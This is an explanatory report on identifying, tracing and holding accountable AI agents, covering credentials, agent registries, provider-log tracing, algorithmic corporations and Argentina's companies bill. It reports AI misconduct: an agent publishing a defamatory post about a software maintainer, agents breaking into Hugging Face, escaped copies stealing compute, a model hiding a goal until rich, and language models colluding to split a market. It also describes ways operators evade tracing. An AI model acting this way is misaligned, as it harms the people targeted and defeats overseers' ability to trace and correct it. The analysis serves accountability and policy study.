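The firm first registers as the principal. A registry confirms that the firm exists and checks who represents it, as a bank does before opening an account. An issuer then gives the agent a credential that refers to the firm's entry and to a secret cryptographic key. The agent can use the key to sign messages in a way that others can check but can't imitate. A thief who finds the credential in an old log can't use it without the key. The firm can make the key harder to steal by storing it in special hardware, or by leaving it with a separate service that signs requests for the agent.

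The credential also limits what the agent may do, how much it may spend and for how long. If the agent starts a sub-agent, it can pass on some of its rights but can't add any. Engineers call this scope attenuation.

| Holder | What it may do | Spending limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Book trains, hotels and a venue | £20,000 | Friday evening |
| Hotel sub-agent | Book hotels in Manchester | £8,000 | Wednesday evening |
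| Price checker, started by the hotel sub-agent | Read hotel websites | Nothing | After one hour |

If the price checker tries to pay for a room, the hotel's software can refuse because the credential doesn't allow payments. Narrowing the rights at each step doesn't limit total spending, though. The main agent could let three sub-agents spend £12,000 each. Each allowance would be within the main agent's own limit, but together the sub-agents could spend £36,000, so somebody also has to keep a running total.

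When the hotel sub-agent books a room, it signs the request, and the hotel keeps a copy. The request should name both the firm and the agent. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, has proposed tokens that do this. Without them, an agent often uses a person's login, such as the office manager's, and the hotel's records then show that the office manager made the agent's bookings. According to a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, 21.9% of organisations gave their agents separate identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared keys.

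Both the firm and the hotel keep logs. Each entry can include a code calculated from the entry before it, so anyone who later changes an entry has to recalculate every later code, and the logs would still not match the other side's copy. The logs should record the details of delegation that *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) asks about, such as which agent acted, on whose behalf, who authorised it, to do what and for how long.

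If the agent starts booking hotels in Madrid, the firm revokes its credential. One existing protocol notifies every service that has signed up for such warnings, so those services can stop accepting the credential before it expires on Friday. Revocation removes the agent's authority but doesn't stop the program from running, so the program has to be shut down separately.

### Long chains and missing links

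One hand-over is fairly easy to verify with today's standards, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed system that could prove which human had authorised an act after three or four hand-overs. Even if such a system existed, small gaps in record-keeping would add up. If each hand-over has a 95% chance of leaving a record, a chain of *n* hand-overs has a 0.95^*n* chance of being fully recorded.

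| Hand-overs | 95% recorded | 99% recorded | 99.9% recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 86% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 98% |

If a company records 95% of its hand-overs, about four in ten chains of ten hand-overs would still be missing at least one record.

Two fairly easy changes would make tracing more reliable. First, the agent that hands over a task and the one that receives it can each keep a record. If each independently misses 5% of hand-overs, both will miss the same one only 0.25% of the time, and the record of a chain of ten hand-overs will be complete about 98% of the time. Second, every credential along the chain can include the principal's registration number. The last agent's credential would then identify who has to answer for the task, even if a missing record in the middle hid how the task reached that agent.

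Real gaps in the records would not be independent. If one careless company lost all its records, every chain that went through it would have a gap, even if every other company kept theirs, and fraudsters would soon learn which company it was.

### Agents that start, copy and merge with other agents

Blycha and colleagues have the most detailed plan for agents that create other agents. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an agent could start a sub-agent or copy itself only if the new agent got its own registry entry, listed under its creator. The deployer would decide in advance how many agents could be created, how long a chain of agents creating agents could be, and which models and computers they could use. The new agent could never have wider permissions than its creator. Revoking the creator's credential would also disable every credential derived from it.

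AULA also prevents an agent from approving the requests of its own copies. When a copy's action needs human approval, the request goes to the responsible person. If the copies send more requests than that person has agreed to handle, the system narrows the copies' permissions or stops them from making more copies until the person catches up.

Registering agents when they are created makes sense, because it is much harder to work out afterwards which agent started which. But AULA is still mostly a design. Blycha and colleagues list a formal threat model and tests with real evidence among their open questions, and they leave the mechanics of the permission limit to a later paper. Most of them work for a company that has applied for patents on the architecture.

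The number of entries could also be a problem. If the 10,000 deployers in the first-bite example used a new instance for each task, they would add a million entries a day. A public register of agents that mostly lasted only a few seconds would not be very useful, even though a computer could easily store it. It would probably be better to register each deployment publicly and require the deployer to keep records of its instances.

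Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the magazine AI Frontiers, want IDs that work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, even if it is copied, split or merged. Their scheme gives each agent a pseudonymous identifier, which they compare to a licence plate. A third-party registry records which person or organisation is behind the agent, but a shop dealing with the agent normally sees only the identifier. If a deal is risky, the shop can ask for more, such as the underlying model, the limits of the agent's authority or the name of the person or organisation it acts for.

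The proposed scheme would record which earlier agents an agent came from, but the proposal doesn't explain how identifiers should work after a merger. The rules could follow company law, where a company formed by a merger usually takes on the debts of both earlier companies. A merged agent could likewise keep links to both its predecessors. Whoever runs it would be responsible for what it does after the merger, and the earlier principals would still be responsible for what their agents did before. Copies are simpler, since each can have a new identifier that links to the original.

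### What standards bodies have adopted

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of AI agents in February 2026. It covers how to authenticate agents, limit their access, stop parties from later denying what they did, guard against hidden instructions and govern the system. NIST also started an initiative on agent standards that month. Otsuka and colleagues found that, by late April, NIST had not yet explained how to put these ideas into practice.

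A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, describes credentials that link an agent to its human or organisational owner. The draft was an individual submission, not an adopted standard, and its security section still read "TODO Security".

The most mature standards cover software in general. One of them, SPIFFE, gives running programs short-lived certificates after checking what they are and where they run. The payments company Block already uses it together with related standards. Agents also have their own protocols for connecting to tools and to one another. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, each agent has a card that lists its skills and how to contact it. The agent's operator writes the card, and the protocol doesn't require anyone else to verify it.

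Some governments have gone further for their own agencies. Blycha and colleagues report that Australian guidance from June 2026 calls for each agent to have a unique identity and access only to the information and tools it needs. In their view, by November the technical protocols could show that an agent existed and had permission to use a system, but still could not show who was legally responsible for it.

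### The agent that attacked a software maintainer

In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, offered a small improvement to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change. Willison (2026) noted at the time that the code was clearly AI-generated. The agent using the account, which Weinstock classed as a fox, responded by publishing a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and linking to it from the discussion.

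At first, nobody knew who ran the agent that had attacked Shambaugh. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he called it untraceable and asked everyone who ran an agent with the OpenClaw software to check whether it was theirs. With a reader's help, he pieced together its activity on GitHub, which showed that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. This suggested that the agent was acting on its own, but did not show who ran it.

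Several days later the operator came forward, but anonymously. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator called the episode a "social experiment" and apologised to Shambaugh if it had harmed him. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

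The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported comments from other programmers, the operator had usually told it to answer them itself without asking. In a later post, *The Operator Came Forward*, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had written the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator had directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent and a human had written it. He had found a few clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. The operator never explained why the agent kept running for six days after the attack.

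The trail led from the blog post to the agent, and then to somebody who anonymously admitted running it. That was enough to get the agent switched off, or at least to make it disappear from GitHub, but not enough to sue anyone. The agent was probably more traceable than Shambaugh thought, because GitHub and the model providers had account records that a court might have ordered them to hand over. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary investigations are good enough for a single incident, but they worry that agents will cause incidents faster than investigators can request records.

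### Finding an agent that has no ID

Chocron and colleagues have designed a way to trace unregistered agents. It relies on providers' logs, since most capable agents send what they read to a model on a provider's servers, and the provider logs it under a customer's account. When agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company could see what they were doing but not whose they were. OpenAI had noticed something odd in its own tests, but the companies connected their observations only when they combined their investigations.

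To link an agent to an account sooner, the police or a website's abuse team would put distinctive text where the agent was likely to read it, such as the invented reference code RMA-7T4Q19 in a support message. They would then ask model providers to search their logs for that code within a short period. A match would identify an account. In tests with operators who weren't trying to hide, this worked nearly every time.

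A more careful operator could use another program to rewrite everything before it reaches the model. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use a combination of features that the agent needs for its task, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. If the program removes these features, the agent does its job badly.

This method might well have worked on the agent that attacked Shambaugh, which spent days reading and answering comments on GitHub. Switching providers would not have been much protection, because whichever one processed the comment would have had the code in its logs. But the method works only while the agent is still reading, so it would have been useless against the phone shop's sales agents, which had all shut down by noon. It also identifies only an account, which the customer may have opened under a false name.

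Tracing an agent through a provider's logs doesn't work if its operator runs the model privately. Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run these models without a provider. Registration has the same weakness. Blycha and colleagues admit that AULA can't stop someone from copying such a model onto a computer outside the system, and can only reduce what the copy can get from registered businesses. Moving money eventually requires a bank or something like one, which can ask for credentials, but an agent can ruin somebody's reputation with only a website that will publish what it writes.

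Credentials can also be false or misleading. An operator can steal a key, run a hundred copies of an agent on one credential, or register an agent in the name of a relative who doesn't know what it does. Special hardware makes keys harder to copy, and a registry that checks documents carefully will catch some impostors. Registering an agent in a relative's name is a less serious problem than it seems, because the law can make the relative answer for the agent or identify who runs it, as it does with the registered keeper of a car.

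Hadfield and colleagues think a scheme could begin without new laws if the industry adopted it voluntarily. That is plausible for shopping agents, because their operators want shops to trust them. But operators who benefit from being hard to trace won't register voluntarily, and their agents are the ones that most need tracing. Shambaugh therefore wants platforms to be required to check who operates an agent. Without that requirement, a platform has little reason to turn away traffic, especially if its competitors don't.

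Strict checks can, however, make agents harder to trace. Otsuka and colleagues warn that if a company blocks every agent without official credentials, some employees will keep using their own agents where the company keeps no logs. Requiring credentials would also favor large firms, which can afford staff to manage them, over hobbyists and small open-source projects, which can't. Graded rules like Weinstock's, which are looser for browsing than for buying, would shut out fewer hobbyists.

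### What tracing costs in privacy

An agent's records can reveal far more about its user than a number plate reveals about a driver. If someone uses an agent to book doctors, write to a lawyer and buy books, its signed requests form a record of that person's health, legal affairs and reading. Otsuka and colleagues point out that cryptography can let an agent prove it has a valid credential without showing what is in it, but a log can still show who asked for the proof and when. A registry operator who sees requests from a divorce lawyer and then from an estate agent can guess that the user is getting divorced and moving house.

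Investigators need to link events across time and companies, but privacy depends on keeping those events unlinked. Otsuka and colleagues found no existing system that provides both traceability and privacy. Tracing an action through model providers also requires the providers to keep logs of what customers send and to search through the logs of innocent people.

The best compromise is probably to divide the records among several parties. Hadfield and colleagues would have an agent use "pairwise" pseudonymous identifiers, normally a different one for each business, so that two shops can't easily match their records on the same customer. The shop keeps a record of what the agent did, the registry keeps a record of who is behind it, and a neutral third party could hold the most sensitive data until a legal process required its release. AULA's public register similarly leaves out the principal's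 name, which the registrar discloses only as the law provides.

This works only where the courts are reasonably independent. A dissident who uses an agent to publish news has much the same reason to stay hidden as someone who uses one to harass a programmer, and some governments would treat them alike. Chan and colleagues add that once someone learns a user's identity, it is hard to stop them from passing it on.

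Requiring IDs only for payments would still have left Shambaugh with nobody to sue. Websites could also require a pseudonymous identifier for any agent that publishes under its own account, and a court could decide whether to reveal the operator's identity. The registry doesn't have to keep the link between identifier and operator forever. People in England normally have one year to sue for defamation, so the registry could delete its records of an agent that only writes blog posts fairly soon after that, and keep records longer for an agent that moves money.

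## Giving a group of AI agents its own company

Tracing an AI agent's act to its operator does little for a victim if the operator has no money. Some legal scholars would therefore put agents in charge of a company that holds money in its own name, so that the agents have something to lose and anyone they harm can sue the company.

A company is the closest thing in existing law to a swarm of AI agents. Suppose a furniture company sells a table with a ten-year guarantee, and a leg breaks after nine years. The company still owes the customer a repair, even if its clerks, managers and shareholders have all changed, and nobody has to find the clerk who made the sale. A promise by an AI agent could outlast the agent in the same way, and already does if the agent works for an ordinary company. Giving agents their own company matters more when they work for a private individual, or when a business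 wants to give them money to spend without risking the rest of its own. It also goes further than ordinary company law, because agents would make the decisions that directors and managers make now.

### Companies without people in charge

Delaware, where many American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that other kinds of company were more flexible. Someone could set up a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners normally don't have to pay its debts, and sign an operating agreement that requires the company to act on a program's output. The founder would then leave the company. If state law let the LLC continue without any owners, the program would control a legal person.

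In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warned about companies run by AI with no human controller. LoPucki expected them to prosper first in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller helps most. A single government would struggle to stop them because a company can move its registration to wherever the rules are loosest.

To help victims get compensation, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in February 2017 to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. The same resolution suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with a registration number linking each robot to its fund. Such registration would suit a robot arm in a factory better than an AI agent whose instances are created and shut down. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood,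 and the Commission never proposed it.

Wyoming and Tennessee have since passed laws that let decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, register as legal entities. A DAO's members usually hold digital tokens, and its rules run as software on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. Arbel and colleagues see only a modest step from these laws to companies run by AI agents, since DAOs and such companies both replace human managers with secure software. But a typical DAO's software carries out rules that people wrote beforehand, while an AI agent makes decisions that nobody specified in advance. Blockchain organisations also tend to protect their members' anonymity, which makes it harder for a victim to identify them.

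### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues call their version an algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. Humans own it, AI agents run it, and it is a legal person like any other company.

The owners of an A-corp must disclose their identities when they form it. If they sell it, the sale takes effect only when they record it publicly, as with a sale of land. Many American states, by contrast, let an LLC's owners keep their names out of public records. Arbel and colleagues also compare an A-corp to a credit card, which lets a shop take payment without learning who holds the account. That comparison seems to conflict with public ownership records, since a shop that had the company's number could look up its owner.

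At the start, an AI manager receives a secret digital key that works as the company's signature. Whoever holds it can spend the company's money, sign its contracts and settle its lawsuits. The manager can also issue keys with less authority, like the limited credentials an agent can pass to its sub-agents. A national register would hold the information needed to check signatures. It could also publish limits, such as one that lets a certain agent commit the company to no more than $10,000 and only until the end of March.

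An act with a valid certificate binds the company, and an act without one isn't legally the company's. This avoids the old dispute over whether an employee's act was part of his job. An A-corp couldn't argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its role, because in law the sub-agent doesn't exist. If the manager gives a broad key to an agent that empties the account, the company bears the loss.

This rule works well for contracts but badly for accidents. A seller can refuse to deal with an agent that has no certificate, but a cyclist can't check for one before being hit by an agent's delivery van. An agent might also publish a defamatory blog post without signing it. Taken literally, the rule would let the company deny that it had done either. A workable law would also have to make the company liable for harm caused by any agent running on its computers or under its control, with or without a certificate.

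When a court finds the company liable, it can seize the company's money and other property, including the computing power its agents run on. Arbel and colleagues want this to deter the agents as well as compensate the victim, so they also expect A-corps to solve the problem of thick identity.

### Will the agents sort themselves out?

Deterring a group of agents is difficult if nobody knows which of them share a goal. Arbel and colleagues leave the sorting to the agents, which they expect to form companies with coherent goals. They call the result a market for personal identity. No A-corp exists yet, so they support the argument mainly with economic reasoning and the experience of human firms.

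Arbel and colleagues start from the fact that an agent needs computing power to pursue any goal and usually does better with money. If agents hold these resources through A-corps, a court that can take the resources away has power over the agents. But an agent can use resources without owning them. Most agents now run on their deployer's account, and the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used systems that nobody had given them. Arbel and colleagues reply that sellers of computing power would rather deal with a registered company they can sue, so an escaped copy would find it hard to buy any. However, a copy that can't buy computing power could still steal it.

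The next claim is that managers will guard the key. In the earlier example, one Claude was told to book a flight to Istanbul and another a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul agent held the key, it might let the other compare the prices of cars to the airport, and give it more freedom once it had proved reliable. An agent could share the key with all its copies if it didn't mind which of them succeeded, but it would keep the key to itself if it wanted to be the one that succeeded. Each company would therefore end up under the control of agents that wanted the same thing.

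For this to work, a manager has to know its own goals, judge other agents' goals and protect the company's property from itself and from them. Arbel and colleagues cite some evidence that models can detect their own internal states, but they accept that agents might not know their goals any better than people do. There is also little evidence about how well agents guard property. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small office shop in 2025, the shop lost money, partly because customers talked the model into discounts. Today's models are far more capable, but they might still give a master key to someone who hid instructions in an invoice.

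A manager must also expect to benefit from what the company saves. Arbel and colleagues suggest letting agents spend some company resources on their own goals, as a kind of salary. However, they concede in a footnote that an owner who disliked those goals could take all the money as dividends and close the company. If the owner can do that, the manager has little reason to save.

Finally, Arbel and colleagues rely on competition to correct managers' mistakes. If two agents with conflicting goals both get the master key, each will hurry to spend the money before the other does. The company will run out of funds and its agents will stop. Human firms fail in roughly this way too, but often slowly, and some owners keep a failing business going for years. Competition also rewards profit, honest or not. A company that defrauds its customers without getting caught will survive, and one set up to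 commit fraud for a single week doesn't need to last any longer. When a badly run A-corp does fail, the same model, with the same faults, will go on running in other companies.

A-corps therefore seem unlikely to become coherent agents on their own. Even if they did, a fine would deter them only if their managers responded to penalties. But if this theory is wrong, a victim can still use an owner's name and a bank account that can be seized.

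### Why registration would be compulsory

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to prefer dealing with A-corps, because a company that lasts can build a reputation and pay compensation. They would still eventually require registration for any agent whose actions affect the public.

Unlike a customer choosing a seller, a pedestrian can't choose which AI-driven car hits him. A dishonest agent may also falsely claim to belong to a company. Some of its customers may not mind because, like money launderers, they don't want records either. Others would rather not know, since checking costs money and drives away business.

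The proposed law would require agents to have a valid registration and require businesses and platforms to check it. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused, and presenting false credentials could be a crime. A milder version would cover only risky activities such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving.

The duty on businesses is probably the more important one, since people who want to stay hidden won't register voluntarily. But Arbel and colleagues promise that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. An agent could then avoid registration by posing as a human customer, and a shop would have to tell the two apart. The law could also make registration compulsory without creating a new kind of company, by requiring an existing business to register its agents in its own name. All of the business's assets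 would then remain available to victims.

### A company with too little to lose

Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, at least at first. Owners could lose what they put into the company but would not normally have to pay its debts. This would encourage people to use A-corps, but it could also make the companies careless.

Suppose an A-corp has $100,000, and its work carries a 1% risk this year of doing $5 million of harm. The expected harm is 1% of $5 million, or $50,000. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000. If a $10,000 safeguard would remove the risk, buying it would leave society $40,000 better off on average but the company $9,000 worse off. A manager that cared only about the company's money wouldn't buy it.

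Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it has too little money to pay for the harm it causes. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in 1986, when people ran the businesses. A human manager might buy the safeguard because he didn't want to hurt anyone or was afraid of prison. An AI manager that responds to financial penalties just as Arbel and colleagues hope could be worse in this respect, because it would correctly calculate whether the safeguard was worth the money to the company and act on the result.

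One remedy is to require more capital. The company would need at least $1 million for the safeguard to be worth buying, and $5 million to compensate victims in full. If the company could earn three percentage points more by putting the $5 million to other uses, keeping it in reserve would cost $150,000 a year, or three times the expected harm. Small firms would suffer most. The rule would also have to stop owners from withdrawing the money after registration.

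An owner may also divide the same capital among several companies. Suppose one company has $2 million and does ten jobs, each with the same 1% risk. Its expected loss averages at least $18,000 per job, so it would buy the safeguards. If the owner splits the business into ten companies with $200,000 each, the expected loss on each job falls to $2,000, and none of them would buy the safeguards. Arbel and colleagues think registration costs will discourage this, and note that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers.

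In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued its owner, who had split his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this alone did not make him personally liable. An owner could divide AI agents among companies even more easily, because copying an agent is much cheaper than buying a taxi.

Compulsory insurance works better, provided the insurer can see what the company is doing. If the company bought $5 million of cover, the premium would be about $50,000 plus the insurer's costs. An insurer that could check for the safeguard would cut the premium by up to $50,000, which gives the company a reason to spend $10,000 on it. If the insurer couldn't check, it would charge the same either way, and the company would have no reason to be careful. Insurers could probably inspect an agent's permissions and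 logs, but they would find it much harder to judge how a new model will behave.

Insurers also rely on accidents not all happening at once. Suppose 1,000 of these companies buy cover. If their accidents are independent, the insurer can expect ten claims a year, or $50 million, and even a very bad year would bring only about twenty. If the companies all run the same model and fail together, the insurer can still expect an average of $50 million a year, but each year has a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $5 billion in claims. A private insurer might refuse that risk, or limit how many customers it accepts that use the same model.

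Another option is to make the owners pay, which works if they are rich enough. But if the owner of the $100,000 company has another $300,000, their combined expected loss is still only $4,000. A dishonest business could also choose a poor owner. Arbel and colleagues object to routine owner liability because owners often can't prevent what an agent does, so making them pay may not deter anything. This objection is weak in this example because the owner could have supplied the $10,000.

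| Rule | Average loss avoided by buying the safeguard | Worth $10,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited liability, $100,000 in the company | $1,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $500,000 | $5,000 | No |
| Minimum capital of $5 million | $50,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, with a premium that reflects precautions | Up to $50,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance, with the same premium for everyone | $0 | No |
| Owner liable, with $300,000 of other assets | $4,000 | No |
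| Owner liable, with at least $4.9 million of other assets | $50,000 | Yes |

Courts can already "pierce the corporate veil" and make owners pay in some cases, such as when an owner has used the company for fraud, mixed its money with his own or left it with far too little capital. Arbel and colleagues want courts to do this readily for A-corps and would consider unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it. Even an uncertain threat can work. In the example, an owner with enough money would buy the safeguard if he thought there was a 19% chance that a court would make him pay the rest of the $5 million.

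Critics may still object that A-corps would shield people from liability for the harm their agents do. The phone shop, for example, could move its forty sales agents into an A-corp that held only $5,000. Arbel and colleagues answer that agency law would still bind the shop if the A-corp negotiated for it, and that the owner would remain liable for ordering wrongdoing or for negligently creating a harmful agent. This should protect the customers who were given the false warranty, but not a stranger whom the agents harmed even though the shop had been careful. Compulsory insurance would best protect that stranger, with more cover for agents that trade shares than for agents that book taxis. The owner should be liable without limit if the cover lapses.

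### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed letting AI agents run companies, but without most of these protections. On 29 May 2026 it sent Congress a bill to replace its 1972 companies law. President Javier Milei promoted the bill in the Financial Times on 4 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he described "non-human corporations" run by AI agents or robots, which could have human shareholders but would not need them.

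The government's draft law, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), begins by defining a company as one or more persons who undertake to contribute to a business. A "person" can presumably be another company, so there might be no human shareholder, but someone still has to put in the first money.

The law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, explains that Article 14 would let automated companies do business through AI agents without any employees, as long as their names included the word "Automated". The company's assets would be available to pay for harm its agents caused.

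Articles 258 to 265 create a separate type of company for blockchain organisations, with stricter rules. Its administrators must be human, and the public register must record their appointment and removal. Its members must identify themselves before buying or transferring a share. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that this type of company also needs a human representative for any act that requires a signature, and a compliance officer wherever money-laundering rules apply.

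The human promoter who sets up the blockchain organisation has unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, but this liability to outsiders ends once the company is properly registered. It would therefore protect a supplier who sold the founders a server before registration, but not a customer whom the organisation cheated a year later.

In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Arbel and colleagues welcomed the bill's general idea but criticised Article 14. They called the word in the company's name "a label, not a leash". A victim can claim the company's assets only after finding out which company's agents did the harm, and Article 14 doesn't require digital keys or disclosure of the real owners. Registrars might not be able to add such requirements themselves because, as Marval notes, the bill stops them from restricting what it allows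 or attaching conditions to it.

According to The Next Web, the historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to the whole idea, arguing that removing an accountable human creates the liability gap that company law exists to prevent. Milei had compared the plan to the Dutch East India Company, and Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire.

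Milei replied in Oficina del Presidente's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that if companies run by AI are riskier than others, knowing which assets a victim can claim matters even more. He also argued that the Dutch company had an army and governed territory because the state had given it those powers, which an automated company would not have.

The point about assets is sound but incomplete, because the A-corp with $100,000 has assets that a court can find and still won't buy the safeguard. Milei also argues that if bankruptcy is like death for an AI, as Harari himself had suggested, then companies run by AI may be more cautious than those run by humans. In the example, the company would have to value its survival at $1 million, ten times its assets, before it spent the $10,000. A profitable company with years of business ahead might do so, but one formed for a single deal would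 not. A manager desperate to avoid bankruptcy might also hide the company's losses.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, defended the bill in the Senate on 24 June. *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas* (Ybarra, 2026) quotes him as seeing no reason to think these companies would be less safe. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) reports that critics raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Before the government sent the bill to Congress, El Cronista had asked who would go to prison for an AI's fraud, and whether an AI could have its own money to contribute as starting capital.

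The debate stalled, then resumed in committee on 11 August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026). By 20 August the government had decided to amend the bill. El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the new version would require a responsible human or legal person, and concludes that this rules out a company with no human involvement. Whether it does depends on the final wording. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said "physical" people would be responsible, but also said the management body would need at least one legal person. A company is a legal person, so one automated company might be able to supervise another.

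The bill was still in committee then. A rival bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies, but it includes rules on identifying their real owners and has "human responsibility" in its title.

### A company's rights and a person's rights

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop, according to The Next Web. He worries that people will begin to treat AI systems as something like persons who deserve rights. Alexander, Simon and Pinard distinguish a company's legal status from a human being's, since the two are easily confused in this debate. A company is a fictional person whose rights legislators grant for convenience and can take away. The state recognises a human being's legal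 identity rather than inventing it, and may not remove certain human rights, such as freedom from slavery.

An A-corp would be a person only in the way that a company is. A court could dissolve it without wronging anybody, and the agents inside would still be things, like the company's computers. Arbel and colleagues say their proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or matter morally. This largely answers Suleyman's objection to giving agents legal standing, though people may still find it hard to remember the distinction when they can hold a conversation with the company.

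Alexander and colleagues doubt that the company form would last if future AI systems deserved rights for their own sake. The owners of an A-corp can sell it or close it, which is reasonable if the agents are tools but would protect them poorly if they deserved such rights. Alexander and colleagues tentatively prefer full legal identity for some such systems and warn that a hybrid of the two kinds of personhood would probably fail.

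Even without human rights, companies can become very powerful. Harari fears that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial, economic and political systems. Milei thinks AI will make it easier to start a business, leading to many small competing companies instead of a few large ones. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI will produce great wealth with or without A-corps, but that without them much of it may go to the few firms that develop the models. Governments could tax A-corps and share the proceeds, keep them out of critical sectors, or let them grow only once they have a good safety record.

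Arbel and colleagues also consider an AI that behaves well only until it is rich enough to stop doing so. They think it is safer for such an AI to build up wealth in a registered company, where a court can seize the assets, than in secret. Other A-corps would have reason to help stop the AI, because they would benefit from a stable legal order. But if those companies ran on the same model, their AIs might have the same hidden goal. Arbel and colleagues therefore suggest that governments could require developers to train models in different ways. Legislators would do better to adopt such rules before A-corps are rich, since companies already spend heavily on lobbying against regulation.

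## Setting limits for many agents acting together

A company can insure its AI agents, take responsibility for everything they do and still contribute to a harm that no single agent causes. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and 1,000 travellers ask their agents to get them a seat home. Each agent checks the airline's website every second, which is a sensible way to find one. Together they overload the site, and blocking any one agent would make almost no difference.

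Besides this congestion, agents can cause a cascade, in which one agent's action sets off another's. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, mention the 2010 "Flash Crash", when about $1 trillion of share value vanished in 15 minutes. Automated trading probably made it worse, because the programs that usually bought what others were selling couldn't take on enough risk to absorb so many sales. Agents that share a model, data or a tool can fail at the same time, which is called correlated failure. Competing agents can also keep prices high without agreeing to do so.

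### Ten failures on average

Like the 1,000 insured A-corps, 1,000 agents that each have a 1% chance of failing on any day will average ten failures a day, whether or not they share a flaw. A shared flaw raises the standard deviation, which measures how much the daily count varies around that average. If the agents fail independently, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3, and most days have between seven and thirteen failures. If they all share one flaw and always fail together, it is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 100.

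Real agents are somewhere in between. For *n* agents that each fail with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of failures is √(*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]), where *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' failures. A correlation of 0.01 would be very hard to notice by comparing two agents, but it raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 10.

| How the 1,000 agents fail | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Chance that at least 100 fail | Chance that at least 500 fail |
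|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10 | About 3 | Practically none | Practically none |
| In ten groups of 100, each on its own model | 10 | About 31 | About 10% | About 1 in 41 million |
| All together | 10 | About 100 | 1% | 1% |

Using ten models instead of one makes fairly bad days more common but disastrous ones extremely rare. A hospital's staff could probably do the work of 100 failed agents for a day, but not the work of 1,000. Farmers plant several varieties of a crop for much the same reason.

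Testing a single agent gives a failure rate of 1% in every row of the table, so a regulator has to watch many agents on the same day to tell the rows apart. The regulator also has to look beyond the model, because agents with quite different models can install the same malicious add-on. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that attackers put 1,184 such add-ons into the public registry used by agents running on OpenClaw.

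### Two firms that split a market

Agents can collude without any of them malfunctioning. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran two simulated firms that could each make products A and B. One firm could make A for $40 and B for $50, and the other had the opposite costs. In each round both firms chose how much to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The models were told to maximise long-run profit. They could see past prices and quantities but couldn't send each other messages.

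An earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, which this one replicates, shows why the firms might stop competing. In that experiment, the price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it the two firms made. If both firms compete in both products, the price settles at about $63 and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only the product it can make cheaply, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. Either firm could then gain $200 in a single round by moving into the other's product. But if that brought back full competition, it would lose about $356 in every later round, so a firm that cares enough about future profits stays out.

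Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how much more the firms specialised and dominated their products than competing firms would. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in same-model and mixed pairs, and ran each version of the experiment 90 times.

| Rules for the firms | Average score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% |
| A written ban in the instructions | 3.02 | 44.4% |
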